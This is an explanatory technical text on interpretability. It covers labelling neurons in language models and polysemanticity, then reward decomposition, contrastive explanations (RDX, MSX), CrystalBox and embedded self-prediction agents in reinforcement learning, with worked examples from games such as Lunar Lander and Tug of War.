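The examples that activate a feature most strongly can suggest a wrong description. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in a 2021 study of the language model BERT and called it an interpretability illusion. Within one dataset, the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple theme, but the same neuron could appear to have a different theme in another dataset. The strongest examples are only a small part of a dataset, which itself covers only a small part of the language.

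A description can miss one of a feature's meanings if the examples all come from one dataset. An annotator can't notice this from the examples alone, because they look coherent. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Someone who labelled it from a general collection of text would probably write "Colorado", and someone who had only storm reports might write "tornado". Searching several datasets, and sampling weaker activations as well as the strongest, makes an annotator more likely to find both meanings. Shone and Dunlap list the way labels depend on the dataset among the reasons researchers moved away from labelling neurons.

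### Does a neuron have one meaning?

The main reason for that move was polysemanticity. Feldhus and Kopf describe the standard view that polysemanticity results from superposition, in which each concept is spread over many neurons. If so, a single label will have low precision however carefully someone writes it. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, since polysemanticity can have other causes.

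In October 2026, Cammarata disputed both. A neuron in a recent language model can activate positively or negatively, which pushes the output in opposite directions, so Cammarata examined the two signs separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these half-neurons had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all differ, so the two figures don't show how much neurons themselves have changed.

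The disagreement is partly about why concepts share a neuron. Superposition would put unrelated concepts together because they rarely interfere. Cammarata argues that neurons mostly grow outward from one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also retested GoogLeNet, the network behind the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret.

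Still, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one role. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as offshoots and acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations. The label "Titanic" would have high precision at a high threshold and low precision at a low one, much as "central reservation" did. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activations, which is a reason to prefer the high threshold. They agree that most neurons have one dominant role but say that some are genuinely polysemantic.

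Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron fires on both password crackers and the Gospels, so it is a clear example of a polysemantic neuron if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single meaning. The finding is therefore compatible with much of the evidence that led people to the standard view. It doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, which measures something else.

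On the standard view, putting one label on each neuron is a mistake, and the annotator should label the features of a sparse autoencoder or allow several labels per neuron. If Cammarata is right, the annotator needs only a modest change, with one label for each sign and a way to mark the cases that don't fit. Even then, exceptions add up when an explanation uses several neurons, as unnamed heat maps did in the bird study. If each neuron had a 90% chance of having one main job, independently of the others, all ten neurons in a long explanation would have one only 35% of the time. The annotator may also name a neuron's job incorrectly even when it has only one.

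The results from Anthropic suggest giving a neuron two labels, one for what activates it and one for what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did something similar in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they selected neurons by both criteria. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

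## Reward types: labels a designer writes before training

A reward's designer usually has names for its parts, but ordinary training adds the parts into a single number, so the network never receives the separate amounts. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) proposed keeping the amounts separate and training the network to predict each one under its own label. Their work is part of the Oregon State project.

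### Tagging rewards in a program

In their example, an agent has 100 steps to collect as much fruit as it can on a grid. Lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than others, and a strike that hits the agent ends the game. The programmer writes the game loop in Python, with a choice point for the direction of each move (up, down, left or right). After every move, the program passes the reward to the choice point, which learns from it.

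The programmer tags each reward with a type. Reaching a fruit gives 2 points, tagged with the fruit's location, and a lightning strike gives −1, tagged "Lightning Strike". The eight fruits and the lightning strike make nine types in total. The main loop hardly changes, but it passes on a list of tagged rewards instead of a single number.

Let $R_c(s,a)$ be the reward of type $c$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each type, the network learns a separate Q-value, $Q_c(s,a)$, which predicts the future reward of that type alone. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the separate Q-values add up to the ordinary one:

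$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The agent chooses the action with the largest sum, so its choice depends only on its labelled predictions. This removes one of the two doubts about built-in concepts, whether the network uses them. A scene classifier, by contrast, could contain an accurate airplane unit and not use it. The dependence is less simple when a network combines labelled predictions non-linearly. The other doubt, whether the predictions are right, remains. The equation holds only if every $Q_c$ predicts reward under the same policy $\pi$, and not every training method ensures this.

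### Explaining one choice over another

To explain why the agent moves right instead of left, a program can subtract one list of Q-values from the other:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason for $a_2$. Erwig and colleagues call the full list a reward difference explanation (RDX) and draw it as a bar chart with one bar per type.

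Nine bars are already a lot to read for a single move, so they also define the minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX. This is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write it as

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|,\qquad \text{MSX}^{+}=\text{the smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

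To find it, a program adds up the advantages, starting with the largest, until their total exceeds $d$.

In one state of the fruit game, the agent prefers right to left. Moving right raises the prediction for one fruit by 0.14, while all the disadvantages add up to about 0.12, so that fruit alone is enough to explain the preference. Explaining why the agent prefers right to up takes three fruits, which together contribute 0.22 against disadvantages of 0.20. Erwig and colleagues checked all pairs of actions for an optimal policy and found that one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases.

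The differences are small, though. A fruit is worth 2 points, so without discounting, a difference of 0.14 corresponds to a 7-percentage-point higher chance of getting that fruit. Someone who reads "right, because of this fruit" might imagine the agent heading straight for it. Printing the number beside the label would prevent this misunderstanding.

Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set, MSX⁻, which contains the disadvantages that make every reason in MSX⁺ necessary. Suppose the three fruits in favour of moving right contribute 0.09, 0.07 and 0.06, and the disadvantages are 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Without the weakest fruit, the advantages would total 0.16. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum exceeds this total. The two largest add up to 0.14 and the three largest to 0.18, so the explanation consists of the three fruits and the three largest disadvantages. If one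 action is better for every type, both sets are empty.

These explanations stay short partly because they compare only two actions. The minimal sufficient explanations that Khan and colleagues introduced for planning problems in 2009 had to prove that the chosen action was better than every alternative. That usually takes more reasons, since an action can beat each alternative for a different reason.

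### Three training rules

A prediction of future reward depends on what the agent will do next, and training methods make different assumptions about this. After each step, the methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare move every $Q_c$ a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

$$Q_c(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big[r_{t,c}+\gamma\,Q_c(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

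Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r_{t,c}$ is the reward of type $c$. The methods differ only in the next action, $a'$.

| Rule | Next action $a'$ | What $Q_c$ comes to predict |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for type $c$ alone | Reward of type $c$ if the agent pursued nothing else |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next in training | Reward of type $c$ while the agent is still exploring |
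| drQ | The best action for the sum of all types | Reward of type $c$ under the finished agent's policy |

Researchers designed the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) to help agents learn faster. Each reward type's values are easier to learn because they can depend on only a small part of the game. According to *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), HRA surpassed human players at Ms. Pac-Man. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) note that the Ms. Pac-Man system relied on another assumption, that the agent moves at random after the next step. Either assumption can produce a good player, but the labelled values then describe a future the agent won't pursue, so a high score isn't evidence that the explanations are correct.

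drSARSA, the type of rule that Erwig and colleagues used, has a milder problem. During training, an agent takes random actions now and then to find out what they lead to. Suppose it does so 10% of the time, with four directions to choose from, while walking along a cliff that costs 10 points to fall off. At each step it has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the edge, which adds about −0.25 to the "cliff" prediction. The finished agent no longer explores and never falls, but its explanations still include the risk. Reducing exploration to almost nothing doesn't solve this, because explanations also need accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects.

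With drQ, short for decomposed reward Q-learning, every type assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the labelled values then become correct. The theorem requires that training keep updating every action in every state indefinitely, with learning rates that satisfy $\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty$ and $\sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty$. Under these standard conditions for Q-learning, with probability 1,

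$$Q^t_c(s,a)\;\to\;Q^{\pi^*}_c(s,a)\qquad\text{for every type } c,\text{ state } s\text{ and action } a,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the total reward. Laroche and colleagues had studied the same rule in 2017 under the name "empathic" planning and shown that the total reaches the optimum. The convergence of each type is harder to prove. Early in training, the best overall action in a state may keep changing, so an update doesn't necessarily bring $Q_c$ closer to its correct value. After a finite number of updates it does.

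The proof covers agents that store a separate number for each state and action in a table. It doesn't cover deep agents, whose neural networks share weights among states, so evidence about them has to come from experiments.

### A treasure and some gold

A simplified case shows how HRA can go wrong. An agent stands beside a treasure that gives a reward of 15 and ends the episode when taken. Gold with a reward of 10 lies three moves away among cliffs, but going there leads to a fall, which gives a reward of −10 and also ends the episode. The agent can take the treasure now or wait one step, and the discount γ is 0.99.

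| Type | Take the treasure | Wait, according to HRA | Wait, according to drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 15 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
| Gold | 0 | 9.70 | 0 |
| Cliff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 24.55 | 14.85 |

If the agent waits one step, both rules value the treasure at 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. HRA adds 0.99³ × 10 = 9.70 for the gold, because the best plan for the "gold" type is to walk over and get it. The value for the "cliff" type is calculated as if the agent stays away from the edge. No agent could carry out all three plans, but adding their values makes waiting look far better than taking the treasure. One step later the agent is in the same position, so it waits again and never collects anything. Its explanation would be that it is waiting because of the gold.

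Under drQ, the best action after waiting is to take the treasure, which ends the episode, so the agent predicts no gold. Waiting is worth 14.85, less than the 15 for taking the treasure, so the agent takes it. The labels are the same under both rules, and someone who checked only the wording of the reward code would find nothing wrong with either agent.

HRA's error follows from a general inequality. Letting every type choose its own next action can never give a lower total than making them share one:

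$$\sum_c\max_a Q_c(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The two sides differ when the reward types disagree about the best action. Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if this disagreement makes waiting look best. If two goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$ are each one step away and reaching either ends the episode, HRA values waiting at $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$. With goals worth 15 and 10, that exceeds the 15 from taking the larger goal whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.6, so the agent waits forever.

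They observed this in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with fruits and two ghosts. With γ = 0.9 and planning done separately for each fruit, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this, and the agent played almost optimally. But when they added random noise to the rewards, the agent could barely detect distant fruits at that setting. The shared rule worked well with γ at 0.9, even with much more noise.

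### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested deep versions of the three rules in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and two treasures worth 1 and 15. The best route leads along a row of cliffs to the larger treasure. The grid is small enough for a program to calculate the exact value of every reward type, which is rarely possible for a trained network. Over five training runs, drQ and drSARSA learned the best route, and their labelled values were almost exactly right by the end. HRA did not learn the route, and its values stayed far from those of the policy it was following.

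The HRA agent got stuck in the cell directly below the larger treasure, where it kept moving right, into a wall, until the episode ended. The separate Q-values showed that it did this because it predicted extra "gold" for all three actions that didn't take the treasure, as in the simplified case. A single total Q-value would have shown only that the agent preferred moving into the wall.

drSARSA and drQ produced much the same explanations in this experiment, so the case against drSARSA is more theoretical than experimental.

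In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. Landing safely earns 100 points and crashing loses 100. Two reward types cover fuel, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. The rest is shaping, extra rewards that guide the agent while it learns. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the shaping into four types: the craft's angle, its distance from the landing pad, its velocity, and contact between its legs and the ground. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land consistently. The HRA agent got worse with training and tended to crash on purpose, either by tipping over or by flying off the screen. Its RDX shortly before a crash showed that it chose not to fire the engine because of the predicted penalties for fuel, velocity and instability that this would avoid.

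Shaping rewards governed almost all of the drQ agent's decisions, which was also a surprise. Even close to the ground, where the researchers expected the danger of crashing to matter most, the MSX consisted of velocity and distance from the pad. They regard this as a warning that the agent may be pursuing the shaping rewards instead of the goal. The RDX doesn't quite establish that, because it contains only differences between two actions. If the craft would land safely after either action, the 100 points cancel out, even if they matter a lot to the policy as a whole.

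MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found signs of the same over-reliance with a different algorithm. Their agents control continuous quantities, such as how hard to fire an engine, so a comparison of two actions is less useful. They instead measure a type's influence, which is roughly how far the agent's action would shift if the type disappeared from the sum:

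$$I_c=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg c}(s,a)\big\|=\lambda\,|w_c|\,\big\|\nabla_a Q_c(s,a)\big\|$$

Here $Q_{\neg c}$ is the total without type $c$, $w_c$ is the weight of the type in the reward, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The right-hand side follows because $Q$ and $Q_{\neg c}$ differ only by $w_cQ_c$. A type can have a large Q-value but no influence if the value is the same whatever the agent does. Two types can also each have a strong influence but cancel each other out. In ten training runs on Lunar Lander, the shaping types for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence to the end.

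### Finding faults with labelled values

Labels also reveal some errors that a total would hide. A velocity penalty can never be positive, but the HRA agent in Lunar Lander predicted large positive values for it. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues found a milder version in their own agent, whose "crash" predictions wavered around zero after it had learned to land. Forcing these predictions to stay negative made them easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent flew.

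MacGlashan and colleagues also compared each type's predictions with the rewards that the agent later received. The predictions for "landing" were wrong just after touchdown. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps later, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime, so they didn't indicate how soon the reward would come. Adding a timer to the observations largely fixed the predictions.

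In another case, a simulated two-legged robot was slow to start walking. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, which suggested that the penalty was keeping the robot from exploring. The researchers started the penalty at 1% of its normal weight and raised it gradually, and the robot made more progress early on.

The labels make training harder because the network must learn several predictions instead of one. In eight test environments, a straightforward version of MacGlashan and colleagues' method performed clearly worse than the same algorithm without reward types. With two corrections, it performed slightly better overall. One correction balances the types when they would push the network's shared weights in conflicting directions.

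A designer could easily overlook that the labelled values describe only the agent's current policy. Someone who doubles the weight of "fuel" can recalculate the sum at once, but the result doesn't show how the agent would behave after training with the new weight.

### Rewards without useful parts

All of this requires a reward with several parts. In chess, an agent might receive a single reward for winning, and with only one reward type, the RDX shows only that one move has better prospects than another. According to *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), most robot tasks have the same problem because the reward records only success or failure.

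Lu and colleagues get around this by rewarding properties of objects. In one simulated task, a robot arm picks up coloured cubes with a suction cup and should leave bowls alone. It earns a "shape" reward for a cube and a "colour" reward that depends on the colour's place in a preferred order. A separate network for each property gives every point in the camera image a Q-value, and the robot reaches for the point where the Q-values have the highest sum. The robot made the best available choice about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for one trained on the combined reward. With ten runs each, this is reasonable evidence that the labels didn't hurt performance, but not that they improved it.

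In one scene, the robot preferred a blue cube that scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape to a red cube that scored 0.017 and 0.745. The explanation is that the blue cube's advantage in colour outweighed its disadvantage in shape. But both objects are cubes, so their shapes cannot account for a difference of 0.23 in the "shape" value. A second blue cube in the scene had a shape value of only 0.426. Each value is a prediction of future "shape" reward, not a description of the object's shape, so the differences might reflect how easily the suction cup can grip each cube, predictions about what the robot will pick up next, or error.

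A designer can also split a task by its stages. Agents built on language models often receive one score for a long series of steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo and Sinha, 2026) divides this score among a fixed list of subtasks before using it in training. The aim, as with HRA, is to improve learning, but the subtasks are named categories and might also be used for explanations.

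### Too coarse or too fine

Even when a reward has natural parts, the designer has to decide how finely to divide it. If Lunar Lander had a single "shaping" type, the explanation for most of the agent's decisions would be "because of shaping", which means little to anyone who didn't write the reward. "Velocity" and "distance from the pad" are better, since a reader can picture them.

Coarse types can also hide a trade-off. Suppose the fruit game had one type for all eight fruits. In the comparison of right and left, the 0.14 for one fruit would be added to the losses on others, and the "fruit" difference could be as small as 0.02. The reader would not see that the agent was giving up some fruits to get another.

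Very fine types cause the opposite problem. The MSX is short when one advantage is large, but not when many small ones add up. If 60 of 100 types favour an action by 0.01 each and the other 40 count against it by 0.01 each, the MSX needs 41 reasons. Its length also depends on how the designer divides the types. Splitting the fruit worth 0.14 into two types worth 0.07 each would lengthen the MSX from one reason to two without changing the agent's behaviour.

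A designer can correctly divide the same reward into types in more than one way. For example, the fuel burned during the final descent could count as "fuel" or as part of "landing". The total reward is the same either way, so drQ would converge to equally good policies, and the theorem guarantees that it would also converge to the correct values for whichever types the designer chose. The theorem doesn't show that one set of types is better than another.

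### The reward but not the cue

Reward types show which rewards the agent expects, but not which features of the scene led to that expectation. If a lander fires its engine to avoid the "crash" penalty, it could be responding to its speed, its tilt or a misread sensor, and the RDX would look the same in each case. In the chest X-ray example, a type called "correct diagnosis" would not have shown that the network was relying on a printed letter.

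Methods that rank the inputs can give the same explanation for different choices. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) gives an example from video streaming, where an agent chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of a video. The agent chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another with a very similar history. LIME, a widely used method for ranking inputs, listed the same inputs for both choices: recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video, and the amount already loaded. Reward types showed that high quality would probably have made the video stall in the first situation but not in the second.

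The xACT plan included visual tools because the two kinds of explanation complement each other. Saulières (2026) lists ten reward-based methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Eight of them split the reward into types, and several of those combine the types with another form of explanation. Combining them doesn't always make the explanation clearer. One method draws the Q-values of each subtask as a heat map over the environment, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) describes the result as hard to interpret and untested with end users.

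### Agents that have already been trained

drQ has to be in place from the start of training, which rules it out for an agent that a company already uses and doesn't want to disturb. CrystalBox, the system that Patel and colleagues built, leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second network to predict the reward types.

The researchers run the agent in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions. For each state and action, they add up the discounted future rewards of each type, and the second network learns to predict these sums. Some runs begin with an action the agent wouldn't normally choose, so that the network also learns about rejected alternatives. In video streaming, the types are picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling. In a second application, an agent controls how fast a computer sends data, and the types are throughput, delay, and lost data.

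On recordings the researchers had set aside, CrystalBox predicted all six types more accurately than methods that simulate a sample of possible futures. It took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling. Its predictions could warn operators of long stalls, all of which the sampling methods missed. The sampling methods detected more of the large changes in quality, but with more false alarms.

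Patel and colleagues also tried training the agent and the predictor together. Giving more weight to either one made the other perform worse, probably because the policy was still changing while the predictor was being trained. MacGlashan and colleagues had shown that joint training can work, but in their design the agent chooses its actions using the labelled values.

CrystalBox predicts what will happen, whereas the values in a drQ agent are what the agent itself expects. Suppose a streaming agent chooses high quality because it wrongly expects that to be safe, and the video stalls. An accurate CrystalBox prediction would have shown a large stalling penalty for that choice, which is a useful warning but doesn't explain why the agent made it. In a drQ agent, the error would appear in the "stalling" value. CrystalBox therefore explains the agent's reasons faithfully only when the agent's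 expectations are about right.

It also needs a simulator and a reward at nearly every step. Where rewards are rare, as in chess or a maze, the sums vary so much between runs that the predictor might need far more examples.

### Language models that name the parts

A reward function often has parts that nobody has labelled. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a language model label them. They give the model the function's Python code and a description of the system, and ask it to rewrite the function so that it returns each part separately with a short name. If the new code fails to run, another language model suggests corrections.

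Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. The agent has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels, and its reward is

$$r_t=-\big[100\,e_{1,t}^2+100\,e_{2,t}^2+\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|^2\big]$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the two water levels, and $u$ holds the pump voltages. The language model split this into the error for each tank and the control effort. A simulation then showed when the agent could expect each penalty. When asked what the agent was trying to achieve at a particular moment, the system answered that the agent was first correcting the level in the second tank, which took some control effort, and would balance all three aims later.

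This is an easy case because the three parts are separate terms in a single line. A reward function with nested conditions, or one that multiplies its parts, would be a much better test. Kim and colleagues report that the system chose the right explanation tool for about 97% of questions, but they didn't score whether it split and named rewards correctly.

A program could easily check part of that by running the old and new functions on the same data and confirming that the parts always add up to the original reward. But if the language model had swapped the names of the two tanks, the sum would still be right. The engineer who wrote the reward would notice the mistake by comparing the names with the code, while a plant operator who saw only the explanations might adjust the wrong tank.

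## Labelled predictions built into an agent's choices

Some games, like chess, have a reward with no useful parts to label. In Cart Pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, each step earns 1 point until the pole tips too far, the cart leaves the track or 500 steps have passed. In Tug of War, the Oregon State team's strategy game, a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. Both games still have many events that a designer could name, such as the cart running off the left end of the track. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) train an agent to predict such events and to choose its actions based only on those predictions. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model also comes from Oregon State and resembles the "annotation concepts" in the xACT plan, which were to be embedded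 in decision networks.

### Predicting more than reward

The predictions are generalized value functions (GVFs). A GVF is the expected future total of a named quantity $f$, given an action now and the policy that the agent follows afterwards:

$$Q_f^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\text{then follow }\pi\Big]$$

Lin and colleagues call $f$ a feature, but the designer's program reads it from the game, so no network has to discover it. Suppose $f$ is 1 when a lander's main engine fires and 0 otherwise. If the agent fires the engine now and for the next two steps, then never again, the GVF with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If $f$ is the reward, the GVF is the ordinary Q-value.

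Some features describe how an episode ends, such as whether the craft landed safely. Others accumulate during the episode. When a quantity has a few meaningful ranges, the feature can record whether the quantity is in a given range, and the GVF then predicts how long it will stay there. Otherwise the feature is the quantity's change from one step to the next, and Lin and colleagues interpret the GVF as how much the quantity will change.

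Discounting makes these values harder to read than their labels suggest. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, γ was 0.99. A craft that was certain to land safely in 200 steps would have a "landing" value of about 0.13, which a reader could mistake for a 13% chance. A quantity that rose by 10 now and fell by 10 a hundred steps later would have a value of about 6.3, even though its net change was zero. The problem hardly arises in Tug of War, where γ was 0.9999 and a game has at most 40 decisions.

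### Choosing from the predictions

An ESP agent computes a Q-value in two stages. A prediction network turns the state and action into $n$ GVFs, and a combining network $\hat C$ turns those into the Q-value:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\big(\hat Q_{f_1}(s,a),\dots,\hat Q_{f_n}(s,a)\big)$$

The combining network $\hat C$ receives only the predictions as input, so the agent can prefer one action to another only if their predictions differ. Reward types are the special case in which each feature is a part of the reward and $\hat C$ adds the predictions together.

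Adding up the damage to each base may not be enough in Tug of War, where a player wins by destroying either of the opponent's two bases. Doing 100% damage to one base wins the game and doing 50% to each does not, but an equally weighted sum is 100 in both cases. A non-linear function can tell the two cases apart.

The design is circular. The predictions depend on what the agent will do later, which depends on its Q-values, which depend on the predictions. Training copes with this by keeping a second copy of both networks, the target networks, which stays fixed for a while or changes only slowly. The agent plays, sometimes at random, and stores each step with its reward $r$ and feature values $F$. For a stored step that led to state $s'$, the target networks pick the best next action $a'$, and training moves each left-hand side towards the right-hand side:

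$$\hat Q_F(s,a)\to F+\gamma\,\hat Q'_F(s',a'),\qquad \hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)\to r+\beta\,\hat Q'(s',a')$$

The primes mark the target networks, and β is the discount for rewards. The first update changes only the prediction network, and the second changes only the combining network, so errors in predicting reward never adjust the labelled predictions. This makes leakage, where a labelled unit carries information beyond its label, less likely than if both networks learned from the reward.

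### When the training converges

Lin and colleagues prove that a simpler version, which stores its numbers in tables, converges. Since the predictions vary continuously, a function $h$ sorts them into a finite number of entries in the combining table, and small enough changes must not move a prediction to another entry. The important condition is what they call Bellman sufficiency:

$$h\big(\hat Q_F^{+}(s,a)\big)=h\big(\hat Q_F^{+}(x,y)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;B[\hat Q](s,a)=B[\hat Q](x,y)$$

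Here $\hat Q_F^{+}$ is the set of predictions and $B[\hat Q]$ is the Q-value, each after one exact update. If two situations share a table entry, they must also have the same correct Q-value, since the agent cannot distinguish them.

Under this condition and the usual ones for Q-learning, the policy becomes optimal with probability 1, and the predictions end up as close as one likes to their correct values, provided the target tables stay fixed for long enough between refreshes. The proof relies on this interval because, while the target policy is fixed, the predictions settle and then stop moving between table entries, which lets the combining table settle too. Each interval between refreshes then amounts to one approximate step of a standard planning method. Lin and colleagues leave open whether training converges when the target tables refresh after every update. As with drQ, the proof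 doesn't cover neural networks.

### Explanations that add up

To explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$, a program takes the differences between their predictions, $\Delta_F$, and gives each a weight. Lin and colleagues call the explanation sound if the weighted differences add up to the whole preference:

$$\hat Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,b)=\sum_i W_i\,\Delta_{F,i}$$

If the combining function is a weighted sum, its own weights satisfy this for every pair of actions. For a non-linear function, they use integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed to explain an output by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. In an ESP model, the predictions for the rejected action serve as the baseline. The program moves in a straight line from those predictions, $X_b$, to the ones for the chosen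 action, $X_a$, and averages the slope of $\hat C$ along the way:

$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial x_i}\big(X_b+\alpha(X_a-X_b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

For example, if $C=xy$ and the predictions are (1, 1) for the rejected action and (3, 2) for the chosen one, the slope with respect to $x$ is $y$, which rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. The slope with respect to $y$ is $x$, which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2. Since $x$ changes by 2 and $y$ by 1, $x$ contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 and $y$ contributes 2 × 1 = 2. These add up to 5, the full change in $C$ from 1 to 6. Lin and colleagues approximate the average with 30 steps, and shorten long lists of contributions to a minimal sufficient explanation, as with reward types.

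Soundness is a weak requirement, however. Weights of 2.5 and 0 would also give 5, but would hide $y$'s contribution. Integrated gradients rule out that answer, but other reasonable ones remain. Changing $x$ first and then $y$ gives contributions of 2 and 3, and the reverse order gives 4 and 1. All three explanations are sound, but each prediction's importance differs between them, and one has a different main reason. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths can also do this, with different results, and they call the choice between the two approaches "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that all such methods involve assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make.

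The baseline assumption is better founded here than in most uses of integrated gradients, because the reader is asking about the rejected action itself. A black image, by contrast, is an arbitrary baseline for a photograph. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) gives some support from medicine. When the baseline is a perfect healthy counterpart of the patient's data, integrated gradients attribute the output only to the signs of disease, and the limit on the error falls as the baseline gets closer to that ideal.

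The straight line is more doubtful, since its midpoints may be combinations of predictions that no action would produce and that the combining network wasn't trained on. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) finds that replacing the line with curved paths that stay close to realistic data doesn't consistently improve the results.

A reader can also misread a sound explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive contribution doesn't generally mean that more of the feature would raise the output. Suppose the combining network computes $C=x(4-x)$, and the prediction $x$ is 0 for the rejected action and 3 for the chosen one. The Q-value rises from 0 to 3, so $x$ gets a contribution of +3. But the curve is already falling at $x=3$, so a slightly higher prediction would lower the chosen action's Q-value.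 For questions like this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can do no better than guessing on sufficiently flexible models, and they suggest querying the model repeatedly instead. That would be easy with an ESP agent, because a program can change one named prediction and run the combining network again.

### Three games

Lin and colleagues compared ESP agents with two standard deep Q-learning agents. One had the same layers as the ESP agents but no training on the named features. The other fed the game state directly into a network like the combining network. Each result comes from ten training runs.

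| Game | Features | Performance of the ESP agent | Fault that the labels exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 8 or 12 | Same as the standard agents | Neglect of the left boundary |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | Same as the standard agents | None in the published examples |
| Tug of War | 17 | Wins nearly every game | Undefended bottom lane |
| Tug of War | 131 | At least as good as the standard agents, but less stable than with 17 features | Negative numbers of surviving units |

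In Tug of War, each player buys buildings that produce three types of unit, which march along a top or a bottom lane towards the enemy's bases. Twelve of the 17 features record the damage that each type of unit does to each of the four bases, and the other five describe how the game ends. A standard agent with a middle layer of 17 neurons never learned to play, probably because the layer was too narrow. The ESP agent passed everything through an equally narrow layer and won almost every game, so the named features seem to have helped it learn. But it played against only one fixed opponent, and this turned out to matter.

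The labelled predictions also have to be accurate, since people will read them. Lin and colleagues took states from the agent's own play, simulated what would follow each possible action, and compared the results with the predictions. The average squared error was small by the end of training in all three games.

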